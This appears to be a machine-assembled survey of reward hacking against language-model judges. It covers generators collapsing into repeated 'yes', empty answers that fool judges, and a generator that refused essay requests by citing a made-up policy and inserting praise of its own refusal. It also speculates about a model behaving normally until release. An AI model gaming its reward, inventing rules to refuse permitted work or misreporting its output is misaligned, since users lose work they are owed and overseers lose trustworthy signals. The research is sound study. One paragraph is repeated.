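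The first usable versions of MiniHF had a conventional reward model built on Pythia-1b, which needed many of the user's own ratings before it was useful. Using a yes/no question instead meant the user didn't have to supply those ratings first. MiniHF also uses its judge in a tree search that writes several continuations of a text and keeps the most promising. The search doesn't train the generator, so JD-P's warning doesn't apply to it.

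The example prompt instructs the judge to answer only yes or no, and to answer no if the text isn't a story. It also includes the line "If you suspect the question is trying to trick you, answer no." The generator's prompt and response follow, each between start and end markers, and then the question about the wedding party.

A judge that followed this prompt would reject a page of "yes" because it is not a story. The instruction about tricks is less relevant than it looks because it covers tricks in the question, and this one is in the response. JD-P doesn't say whether the runs that collapsed used this prompt. If they did, telling a judge of this size to reject such text and clearly marking the generator's words did not prevent the collapse.

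The example training command sets the KL weight to 1.0. If that weight works like β in the previous section, a collapse is hard to explain. A reward equal to the probability of "yes" can rise by at most 1, while at a β of 1.0 even a one-word reply that the starting model writes once in 10,000 tries incurs a penalty of 9.2. The log-odds reward hardly changes this, because a reply that raises the judge's probability of "yes" from 0.1 to 0.999 gains 9.1, still slightly less than the penalty, and a long row of "yes" would normally incur a much larger one.

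The project's README doesn't give the reward formula or explain how the program applies the penalty, so several explanations are possible. The program might average the penalty over the tokens of a response. The command sets the response length to 256, presumably in tokens, so a weight of 1.0 would then act like a β of 1/256, or about 0.004. In the earlier worked example, that is low enough for "yes" to win with the log-odds reward, though not with the probability. The collapsed runs might also have used a different weight from the one in the command. Or training might have moved away from the optimum because the updates were noisy, since each update in the example command uses only 16 responses, in eight batches of two.

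The warning is one sentence long. JD-P gives no training curve, number of steps or sample of the output, and describes the training as "still not robust". The warning shows that the collapse happened to at least one competent developer with a frozen judge, but not how often it happens or which part of the setup caused it.

### How the text fills up with "yes"

JD-P (2023) gives more detail. It is a machine transcript of a conversation between John David Pressman (JD-P) and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly column on AI. Mowshowitz recounted the process from a description he had read. The generator starts to add the word "yes" to its sentences, later uses it more than once in a sentence, and finally writes nothing else. Pressman didn't dispute this account and later spoke of a smooth path to the "yes spammer". This is the gradual route that the theory predicts.

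JD-P stressed that nothing inside the generator has to plan the collapse to "yes". Some AI safety researchers worry about a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that pursues its own goals and might deceive its developers during training. Ordinary weight updates are enough to cause the collapse without one.

Mowshowitz asked why the process doesn't correct itself. He argued that a person answering yes or no would eventually lose patience and say, "no, stop saying yes all the time". The generator's reward would then drop, and it would move away from repeating "yes". JD-P replied that AI feedback involves no such person, and that the flaw is in the judge model.

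Mowshowitz then asked why the process doesn't correct itself. He reasoned that a person answering yes or no would eventually lose patience and say, "no, stop saying yes all the time". The generator's reward would then drop, and it would stop repeating "yes". JD-P replied that with AI feedback there is no such person, and that the flaw is in the judge model itself.

The objection about human judges is sound if a person reads outputs throughout the run. It applies to less of ordinary RLHF than it seems to, because in the InstructGPT recipe people label outputs first and a reward model then replaces them. Like a model answering a yes/no question, that reward model won't start scoring a pattern lower because it has seen it too many times. Mowshowitz's point still suggests having someone read a few outputs at intervals and stop the run when they turn strange, since a stray "yes" in every sentence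 is easy to spot.

He didn't think human judges would solve the larger problem. He expected a very capable model with unlimited access to human feedback to work out which words get people to press the yes button. The winning text would be "complex and intelligent" instead of stupid and simple, so it would be harder to recognise as a failure. JD-P also thought that such a model would find some strange way to exploit even literal human feedback. Both were predicting how models far beyond those of 2023 would behave, and neither offered data. Simple tricks work on people too, since human raters already tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

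JD-P also said that training normally ends in some degenerate outcome of this kind if it continues, and that the public rarely hears the details because most people who do such work have signed confidentiality agreements. If so, we can't infer much about how common these collapses were from how few were published in that period, and outsiders had to take JD-P's word that they were the normal result.

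### Stopping early

The common remedy is early stopping, which means ending training before the output breaks down. JD-P called this "terrible" because developers knowingly use an objective that would ruin the model if they let it run.

Other practitioners describe the same limit. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that developers can't run RLHF for too long because the model quickly learns to game the reward model. The lecture in the RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* states the general rule that "Optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it." This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but "always" is too strong for a run with a KL penalty heavy enough to cancel the reward gained from the bad outcome.

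Early stopping works best when the good changes come first. For example, a generator may learn to write wedding stories in the first few hundred updates and only later start to add "yes". Developers can't use the judge's score to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising. They need another measure that changes when the generator starts adding "yes". A sentiment classifier like Gallego's may not help, since it might well rate a page of "yes" as positive.

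JD-P's deeper objection was that a generator stopped early has still moved partway toward producing only "yes". With a small model, the result may be just a few stray words. But JD-P imagined a much more capable model that understood it was in training. Before it became a yes spammer, such a model might come to want approval for its own sake, behave normally until its release, and pursue "yes" afterwards. Stopping the run before any visible failure would then be falsely reassuring. MiniHF's collapse to "yes" required no awareness or intention, so it is not evidence that a model would hide such a goal.

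### Averaging in the original weights

JD-P had found a way to train for longer. The program periodically averages the generator's weights with those of the base model, which is possible because the two have the same structure, and then continues training from the average. JD-P said that this undoes some of the damage from the flawed reward while letting the model gain more of the good effects. The averaging delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and JD-P called it an unprincipled hack.

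Averaging the trained weights equally with the original weights halves every change that training has made. Suppose each stretch of training shifts the weights by one unit in the same direction. The first averaging reduces the total shift from 1 to 0.5, the second from 1.5 to 0.75, and the third from 1.75 to 0.875. The shift always stays below 2, so if the collapse needed a shift of 3 units, regular averaging would prevent it.

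JD-P saw only a delay, so either the collapse needed a smaller shift or the stretches of training did not all push equally hard. The second is plausible because once "yes" is common in the generator's output, there are many more examples of it to reward, so each stretch may push harder towards it than the last.

Averaging also weakens good and bad changes alike, halving the generator's skill at writing wedding stories along with its tendency to write "yes". JD-P's claim that more of the good parts get into the model holds only if training restores the good changes faster than the bad ones. JD-P gave no measurements of either and didn't say how much longer the generator could train.

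### Rewarding the steps as well as the outcome

JD-P wanted a better solution than either of these and started from an old thought experiment. An AI whose only goal is to make people happy might put them all on a heroin drip. Most people recoil from that, and JD-P thought this was because they have come to value the things that usually lead to happiness, such as friends and work, as well as the feeling itself. Philosophers and AI researchers call a goal terminal if it is valued for itself, and instrumental if it is valued because it leads to a terminal goal.

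JD-P therefore proposed rewarding the intermediate steps that lead to a good result as well as the result itself. The generator would then learn to follow the process as well as reach the outcome, because a shortcut that skipped the process would earn less reward. JD-P expected that "a little bit goes a long way". Mowshowitz described the idea as adding some conservatism to the reward. Both saw the drawback that a generator that must do everything as a person would can't find better methods that no person would think of.

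For a wedding story, the steps might include introducing the couple, giving the guests a reason to gather and describing the ceremony. A page of "yes" does none of these things, so it would lose most of its advantage if the judge scored the steps reliably.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs an example in which rewarding instrumental goals leads to the worst possible result. The paper is responding to almost the same hope, that such rewards simply encourage an agent to complete tasks as a human would.

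The example has three states. An agent in the common state receives no reward. When it tries to leave, it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise stays where it is. Each step at the instrumental goal gives a reward of −1. From there the agent can stay, or move to the terminal goal and receive a large reward M, after which it returns to the common state.

With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99. That is about 0.97 per step, the best the agent can do. Suppose the designer wants to encourage progress and gives the agent a reward of 5 for each step at the instrumental goal. A full round then earns 105 in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step, so the agent stays there permanently. By the true reward it loses 1 at every step, and no behaviour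 could do worse. Any reward above 0.99 at the instrumental goal has the same effect, and 0.99 is less than 1% of the reward for the terminal goal.

Marklund and colleagues proved a more general version for this three-state example. They considered a designer who rewards a mixture of the true reward and the state's value, which is the future reward an ideal agent can expect from that state, compared with its long-run average. However small the share of value in the mixture, the agent ends up with the worst possible result if M is large enough and ε is small enough. This contradicts JD-P's expectation that a little instrumental reward is safe and sufficient.

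The mixture can also arise unintentionally. When people compare two short clips of an agent, they tend to prefer the one that ends closer to the goal, even if neither reaches it. The standard way of fitting a reward model treats that preference as a sign that the closer position is good in itself. Marklund and colleagues proved that with enough comparisons between single steps, the learned reward equals the value function apart from a constant.

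Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a real case from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. Researchers trained an agent on a reward learned from human comparisons, and it climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Van Roy attributes this to the same confusion of means and ends.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever two conditions hold. First, the states with high reward are hard to visit often. Second, some other states are easy to visit often and have high expected future reward, but give well below the average reward while the agent is in them.

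Whether story writing meets these conditions depends on how the program rewards steps. If it rewards the generator each time a wedding guest is introduced, the generator can introduce guests until it runs out of tokens, and the wedding never takes place. If the program rewards each step only once, that loop adds no reward. Another option is to reward the change in value from one step to the next. In the three-state example, staying at the instrumental goal then adds no bonus, and gains and losses cancel out over a full round, so the best behaviour is the same as under the true reward. The result of Marklund and colleagues therefore doesn't refute every form of JD-P's proposal, but it shows that adding rewards for good steps can do serious harm if nobody checks what happens when an agent repeats them.

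A more specific problem is that the step rewards depend on the judge's scores. JD-P wanted to credit the steps that lead to a good conclusion, but those scores determine which conclusions count as good. In a run that is already drifting, a page of "yes" counts as good, and the steps leading to it are passages with fewer repetitions of the word. Rewarding those steps would reinforce the process the program was meant to prevent. For JD-P's idea to work, the generator must learn sound habits before the judge's flaw matters, or the step rewards must come from a separate, more reliable source.

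### A proposed experiment

A listener later suggested a small experiment to test JD-P's idea. A researcher would train a generator until it became a yes spammer, saving the reward function at intervals, then train again with a weighted sum of the saved reward functions to see whether the collapse went away. Varying the weights would show where the boundary between collapse and no collapse lies. There seem to be no published results.

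The design would make sense only with a judge that changes during training. MiniHF's judge is frozen, so every saved copy of its reward function would be identical, and a weighted sum of them would only rescale the same reward. A researcher could instead save copies of the generator and reward text that the earlier copies would have been likely to write, but this is close to an ordinary KL penalty with several reference models.

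A more direct test would train the same generator several times against an outcome question alone, and several times against the outcome and a set of steps, with the same KL weight throughout. The share of "yes" among the generated words would show when each run began to collapse. The generators that Gallego and JD-P used were small enough that a single researcher could run this test.

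## Controlled experiments on training against a language-model judge

Controlled experiments track real quality during training, which Gallego and JD-P didn't do in their runs. People are too slow to score every stage of a long run, so most of these experiments use a stronger model as a second measure of quality. This works only as long as the generator doesn't learn to exploit the stronger model too.

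### How real quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A "gold-standard" reward model replaced human labellers, and a second reward model, the proxy, was trained on its labels. The researchers then trained generators against the proxy and recorded the gold model's scores. Both reward models were conventional, so neither was asked a yes/no question.

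The gold score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the generator and its starting model, and let R be the gold score, counted from the starting model's level. The formula that fitted reinforcement learning, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) restates, is:

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the size of the proxy and on how much data it learned from. By this formula, the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level when d is *e* times as large. Because the KL divergence is d², the generator has lost its whole gain once the divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, for example, the score peaks 2.2 points above its starting level at a KL divergence of 55 and returns to that level at 403.

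The peak is broad. At twice the best KL divergence, the generator still has 92% of its maximum gain. This leaves a wide margin for early stopping in terms of distance, but not necessarily in training time, which the formula doesn't include. A generator can move far in a few updates, and later experiments recorded sudden jumps in KL divergence just as training went wrong.

Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty. At a given distance, it raised the generator's proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty therefore mainly keeps the generator from going too far, which stopping early also does. Larger generators scored better overall but gained less from training, and they peaked at about the same distance as smaller ones. Best-of-N sampling reached and passed its peak at a smaller KL divergence than reinforcement learning did.

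A developer can't use the formula to calculate a safe distance in advance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clear law for its effect. But the shape of the curve seems to be general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* applied the same formula to methods that train a generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With quality measured by GPT-4's preferences, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

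Someone who stops a run only when the checkpoint average drops may stop late, because the average can miss the start of the decline. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) followed matched outputs from one checkpoint to the next in a small training pipeline, with two outside language models as judges. Under aggressive PPO settings, the learned reward rose while the judges' scores fell in 14.45% of these transitions. In 3 of 12 settings, the checkpoint averages did not reflect such cases.

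### Gains from an off-the-shelf judge

A mediocre judge can still improve a generator. In their direct RLAIF experiments, Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 XS, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, to rate outputs from 1 to 10. The reward was the probability-weighted average rating, rescaled to between −1 and 1. The generator was also a PaLM 2 XS. For summarizing Reddit posts, it was first trained on example summaries. For helpful dialogue, it started as an exact copy of the judge.

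Human raters preferred the generator trained with direct RLAIF to the starting model 74% of the time for summaries and 66% of the time for dialogue. They also preferred its summaries 60% of the time over those of a generator whose reward model had learned from PaLM 2 XS's comparisons.

But PaLM 2 XS agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs of summaries, compared with 78.0% for the largest PaLM 2. Training apparently worked even though the judge only weakly favored the summaries people preferred.

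Lee and colleagues suggest that direct RLAIF did better partly because a trained reward model goes stale. The reward model is trained on outputs from the starting generator, but the generator's outputs change as training continues. An off-the-shelf judge isn't trained on those early outputs, so it can't go stale in this way, though its scores may still be unreliable on unusual text.

The raters compared finished generators, so their preferences don't show whether quality had already peaked or what further training would have done. In a related experiment, a larger PaLM 2 labelled the data for a reward model. The researchers noticed that several summaries ended with the stock phrase "How do I get over this?", although the original posts didn't include that question.

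### A yes/no judge that approved empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that closely resembles JD-P's collapse. The generator was the base model Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The generator wrote four answers to each of 30,000 questions. The judge received the question, the generator's answer and a correct reference answer, and replied YES (reward 1) or NO (reward 0).

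During this single pass through the questions, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply. The researchers then gave the generator 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with nothing but the same two-word heading, of the kind that introduces a worked solution. Most of its other answers were only promises to solve the problem step by step. The judge accepted about 90% of these empty answers.

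Honest answers would have received a higher reward than the bare heading only if the judge had accepted over 90% of them, which a pretrained model of this size probably could not achieve. The KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, was far too weak to offset the difference. If the starting model would write the bare heading as its whole answer once in 10,000 tries, the penalty for writing it every time is only about 0.09, while a rise in acceptance from 50% to 90% adds 0.4 to the average reward. The run also normalised its rewards, which changes this balance somewhat.

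The judge had advantages that a judge of stories or film reviews usually lacks. It was ten times the size of the generator and had the right answer in its prompt. The researchers' standard prompt for general-purpose judges also includes an instruction to answer NO if a solution is unclear or incomplete.

### Why agreement with people didn't reveal the flaw

After the collapse, Zhao and colleagues tested 12 judges on ten empty answers, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and headings in several languages. They submitted each one as the answer to every question in five test sets, and it was always wrong. They also had five people check 500 ordinary answers and measured each judge's agreement with these people by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Master-RM-7B, in the last row, is a judge they trained to resist empty answers.

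| Judge | Agreement with people on ordinary answers | Empty answers accepted (average) | Empty answers accepted (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Fine-tuned judge from Su and colleagues | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

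A developer who compared the two Qwen models on ordinary answers would choose the larger one, which accepted five times as many empty answers. Ordinary answers include almost no bare headings, so testing on them can't show how a judge scores a bare heading. Other well-known models did better on average but still did badly in some cases. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 12.4% of the empty answers overall, but on one set of mathematics problems it accepted a blank space 57.7% of the time.

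Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the generator's answer. They tested this by removing the question from the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty answers fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics and from 54.0% to zero on competition problems. But it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions, so this can't be the whole explanation. Thakur and colleagues had offered a similar explanation for judges that accepted a bare "Yes".

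Having the judge reason in writing and take a majority vote over five attempts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%, so it wasn't a dependable fix. Blocking the known phrases wouldn't be enough either, because an automatic search for similar phrases found some that GPT-4o accepted up to half the time.

Retraining the judge worked much better. The researchers started with the 160,000 judged answers that Su and colleagues had used to fine-tune their judge. They had GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and added these sentences to the data with the label NO. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined data to make Master-RM-7B. None of the ten test phrases was in the added data, so the judge hadn't memorised them. Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, since Su and colleagues'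 judge, built on the same model, was already down to 1.1%.

Zhao and colleagues tested the retrained judge only on fixed outputs. Its low error rate shows that a new generator wouldn't be rewarded for using these particular phrases, but the generator might learn to exploit a different flaw during a long training run.

### Judges that reason before they score

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, researchers at Meta and Yale tested whether a judge is harder to exploit if it reasons before scoring. They used the gold-standard design, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. It scored about 164,000 outputs on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges to reproduce those scores, some immediately and others after reasoning.

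Three generators with 4 to 8 billion parameters then trained for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the judge's probability-weighted average score. The gold judge rated the generators on 1,000 requests they hadn't trained on.

Most generators trained against judges that didn't reason eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and raised the peak, but every run ended with the generator severely exploiting its judge. When generators trained against judges that had learned to reason from the gold judge's written reasoning, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

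| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | falls |
| 4B, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | rises |
| 8B, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | rises |
| 8B, reasons, but learned only from the gold scores | 86.0 | falls |

The agreement figures are percentages of a perfect score on a measure that corrects for chance. They don't predict the outcome, since the 14B judge agreed with the gold judge more than the 4B reasoning judge did.

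The researchers then read more than 100 outputs from the Llama-3.1-8B generator trained against the 4B reasoning judge. The generator had learned to refuse requests. When a user asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, it answered that a platform policy forbade it to write text. It then marked the end of its response, added a note that the response had correctly refused, and made up a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The gold judge gave this a 9. The researchers found the same strategy in every output they read.

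The gold judge's prompt already included a warning about text written to win a high score. Several more changes to the prompt, aimed at this strategy, didn't stop it. The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The generator scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of the much stronger Gemini 2.5, which scored 85.2%. The two Qwen generators didn't do as well, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

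The gold score had therefore stopped measuring quality. This probably happened because the reasoning judges had learned the gold judge's errors along with its reasoning, so a trick that worked on one also worked on the other. Even a much larger model is a poor second measure if the training judge learned from it, and the success against GPT-4.1 suggests that switching to another company's model may not be enough. The researchers found the problem by reading the outputs.

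Qwen3-4B was the only judge in the study used without fine-tuning, which makes it the closest to a zero-shot reward. It reasoned before scoring responses from Llama-3.1-8B and the other generators. The scores it gave rose quickly during training, but the gold score improved only slightly.

### Correcting the judge during training

If a judge is reliable only while the generator stays close to the starting model, developers could update the judge as the generator changes. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested how much expert help this takes. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and another copy of Qwen3-8B scored them. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert, giving written feedback and a score out of 100.

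Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points, but the stories lost their variety as the run continued, and the researchers had to choose a cut-off by hand. When they trained against the uncorrected Qwen3-8B judge, the expert's score rose by only about 3 points and began to fall within a few hundred steps.

| Judge | Share of the 39-point gain | Expert judgments, compared with direct training |
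|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected Qwen3-8B | 8% | used only to find the peak |
| New scoring instructions based on expert feedback | up to 35% | about one-fiftieth |
| Fine-tuned on some expert feedback | about 80% | as little as one-twentieth |
| Fine-tuned on more expert feedback | 100% | about one-third |

Ye and Benton also give a simple account of when a judge helps. In one small training step, the probability of each output y changes by roughly η π(y) A(y), where η is the step size, π(y) is the current probability of y, and A(y) is the judge's score for y minus the average score. If R(y) is the expert's score, the average expert score changes by:

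η Σ π(y) A(y) R(y)

The sum is the covariance of the two scores over the generator's current outputs. The step improves the stories if the covariance is positive and makes them worse if it is negative.

This explains how the same frozen judge can help at first and do harm later. Suppose half the stories are dull and half are lively, and both the judge and the expert prefer the lively ones. The covariance is positive, so training makes lively stories more common. Once all the stories are lively, that shared preference no longer distinguishes them. The rewards then depend on the judge's other preferences, such as length, which the expert may not share.

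The formula is only an approximation for small steps. In the experiments, the correlation between the judge's and the expert's scores fell as training went on, and it fell faster for judges that were easier to exploit. But the expert's score sometimes dropped while the correlation was still positive.

Judges were much harder to exploit when they learned from the expert's written feedback as well as the numerical scores. One judge learned only from the scores, and the generator began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update, even though it had as much data as the best fine-tuned judge. New scoring instructions helped the first time, but further revisions helped little. The researchers also found it hard to undo overoptimisation once it had happened, so it is better to correct the judge before quality falls.

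In a second setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for research experiments, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. The uncorrected judge, also Haiku 4.5, achieved 39% of the possible gain. New instructions did no better, while fine-tuning achieved the full gain with a tenth of the expert judgments. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and results varied considerably between runs that differed only in random seed.

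### Generators that supply their own reward

In the experiments by Africa and Ting, models graded their own answers and inflated the grades. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded agreement among a model's answers instead of having it grade them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. The program treated the most common final answer as correct and gave every solution that reached it a reward of 1. As an independent measure, they tested the model's accuracy on three sets of competition problems it hadn't trained on.

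Training against the judge roughly doubled the generator's accuracy at its peak. On two of the three training sets, the peak was about as high as when the reward was based on the true answers. On the third and hardest set, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The reward and the KL divergence both jumped when accuracy collapsed, and the generator began writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem.

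No strategy could earn a higher reward, because 32 identical answers always agree and the reward doesn't depend on whether they are right. Training also collapsed on one of the easier sets after more than two passes through the problems.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid collapse. The first was to stop training early, and true answers to 1% of the problems were enough to find the peak. The second was to train on only the easiest third of DAPO, which prevented a collapse over three passes. The program could identify these problems without true answers by checking how often the starting model's solutions agreed. The third was to fix all the answers before training by a vote among the starting model's solutions. Training then stayed stable and reached a similar accuracy.

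The last remedy seems to conflict with *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, in which the generator exploited the reward when a frozen copy of the starting model computed it, but not when the generator's own updated weights did. However, that reward measured self-certainty, and a frozen model can give a high self-certainty score to any text. A fixed answer key accepts only one answer to each problem, so a generator that gave the same answer to every problem would receive almost no reward.

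Training on a set of only 30 problems didn't cause a collapse either. The generator soon settled on one answer to each problem, and accuracy stayed high. Nearly all solutions to a problem then earned the same reward, so further training had almost no effect. A large set keeps providing new problems on which the solutions still disagree, so training keeps pushing the generator towards one answer that fits them all.

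Collapse seems to be common with this kind of reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes it as frequent in self-rewarding methods and attributes it to the generator producing its own reward from a single view of the data. The paper's method adds a second view and separates the reward from the current generator, which made training stable.

### A judge that never saw the story

Sometimes a generator exploits its judge because the judge lacks the information it needs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (ICLR 2025) reported that ordinary training with human feedback made models more convincing to people but no more correct. In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Fluri, Chandna and Carroll (2026) report that they wanted to build on this result but found problems in the paper's code.

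In the main task, a generator read a long story, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The judge, a conventional reward model, received the question, both answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it. The code also cut the generator's copy of the story so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question.

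When Fluri and colleagues repeated the training, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as the original paper had reported. The generators picked the same letter about 98% of the time, "A" in some runs and "B" in others. Before training, the model already chose "B" 88.5% of the time. Since neither the generator nor the judge could usually identify the right answer, arguing persuasively for a fixed letter was a reasonable way to earn reward.

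The researchers then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because it can read longer texts, and had the generator reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. To separate the causes, they kept the new model and the reasoning but withheld the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell. Access to the story therefore accounts for most of the gain, while the new model or the reasoning was enough to stop the decline.

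The original researchers replied that the limited information was part of the design, since human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. Fluri and colleagues answered that those judges had other aids and that the original paper never mentions the restriction. They tested only one of the original paper's settings and didn't repeat its study with people. They also accepted the general claim that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

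The same mistake is easy to make with a yes/no question. If the prompt asks "Is this summary accurate?" but leaves out the original text, the judge can reward only how accurate the summary sounds. A developer can check for this by trying to answer the question from the judge's prompt alone.

### What the generators wrote instead of "yes"

None of these experiments ended with a generator that wrote only "yes". Only one of the runs that collapsed, by Zhao and colleagues, used a yes/no verdict, and its judge was far larger than the models MiniHF was built for.

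The texts that earned high rewards are some evidence about the cause. If judges approved of a text mainly because their own answer would continue its pattern, generators should end up writing rows of "yes" for a yes/no judge and rows of nines for a judge that scores from 0 to 9. The bare heading in the run by Zhao and colleagues and the invented policy in the Meta and Yale experiment have neither form. The note that praised the refusal comes closest, because the judge read a favourable verdict just before writing its own.

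This is only weak evidence against the pattern explanation, because the flaws that training exposes in a judge tend to be triggered by text close to what the generator already writes. A model that solves problems probably starts many of its answers with a heading, so it only had to leave out the rest. A model that writes stories would start from different text, and stories often include a character who says "yes".

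## Many questions and several judges in place of one

A generator trained on a single question only has to find one kind of text that the judge scores too highly. Developers therefore often split quality into many narrower questions, and some use more than one judge. Both changes can remove some flaws in the reward, but neither helps much against text that the judge scores highly whatever the question, or against a mistake that all the judges share.

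### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric lists criteria for a good response, usually to one prompt, and gives each criterion a weight. The judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and a program combines the answers into one reward. Gallego's average of two questions about film reviews was a small version of this.

Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn, and the rubric has four questions.

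| Question | Weight | Good answer | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it say to cool the burn under running water? | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Does it say when to see a doctor? | 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Is it easy to follow? | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Does it recommend putting butter on the burn? | 3 | no | no | yes |

A response earns a question's weight if the judge gives the good answer, and the reward is the total divided by 12. Response A earns 5 + 1 + 3 = 9 and response B earns 5 + 3 + 1 = 9, so both get 0.75. Under this rubric, recommending butter loses as many points as not mentioning a doctor. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula.

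Language models write most of these rubrics, because each prompt needs its own. The instructions in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) call for criteria that a judge can answer separately with "yes", "part" or "no", and that a generator can't easily satisfy with templates, keyword stuffing or excessive length.

### What training on rubrics has achieved

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on medicine and science, with about 20,000 prompts for each. The generator was Qwen2.5-7B and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. Stronger models used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt.

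A smaller experiment used 3,500 prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, all from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors.

| What the judge had when it gave its rating | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The prompt and response only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
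| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

For all of these rewards, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues also tried the weighted sum of yes/no answers, but the single rating did better overall.

In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded the generators both during and after training, so the medical scores could reflect grading errors that the generators had learned to exploit. The science results don't have this problem, because the test was multiple choice. On that test, training with rubrics beat training with plain ratings by up to 7% in relative terms.

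*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used yes/no questions for general requests. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote checklists of these questions for 130,000 user instructions and scored responses from 0 to 100 on each question, averaging 25 sampled scores each time. If a program could check a requirement, such as the number of commas, the program's result also counted. The researchers used the weighted averages to pair better responses with worse ones and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs.

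With checklists, the generator's score on InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. When the same judge scored responses without a checklist, the score fell to 76.1%. Of the methods compared, only checklists improved results on all five benchmarks.

Even so, early versions sometimes produced an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers added to every checklist a question about whether the response directly addressed the request, and gave that question the maximum weight. Their generator also had little opportunity to find further flaws, because it trained for two passes over a fixed set of responses and never received scores for new ones.

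### How widely developers use rubrics

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes rubrics as a standard way to train language models on tasks without checkable answers. Company documents confirm that developers use rubrics, but give little idea of how much. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that writes research reports and a judge trained to apply rubrics whose items can have positive or negative weights. The judge gives one of three verdicts on each item, and a program reduces these to two under the principle "no reward unless fully satisfied".

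Much of the other evidence comes from company research papers. *Rubrics as Rewards* and the study by Mahmoud and colleagues are from Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, and some of the work on checklists was done at Apple. These papers show that companies take the method seriously, but not how much of a commercial model's training depends on it.

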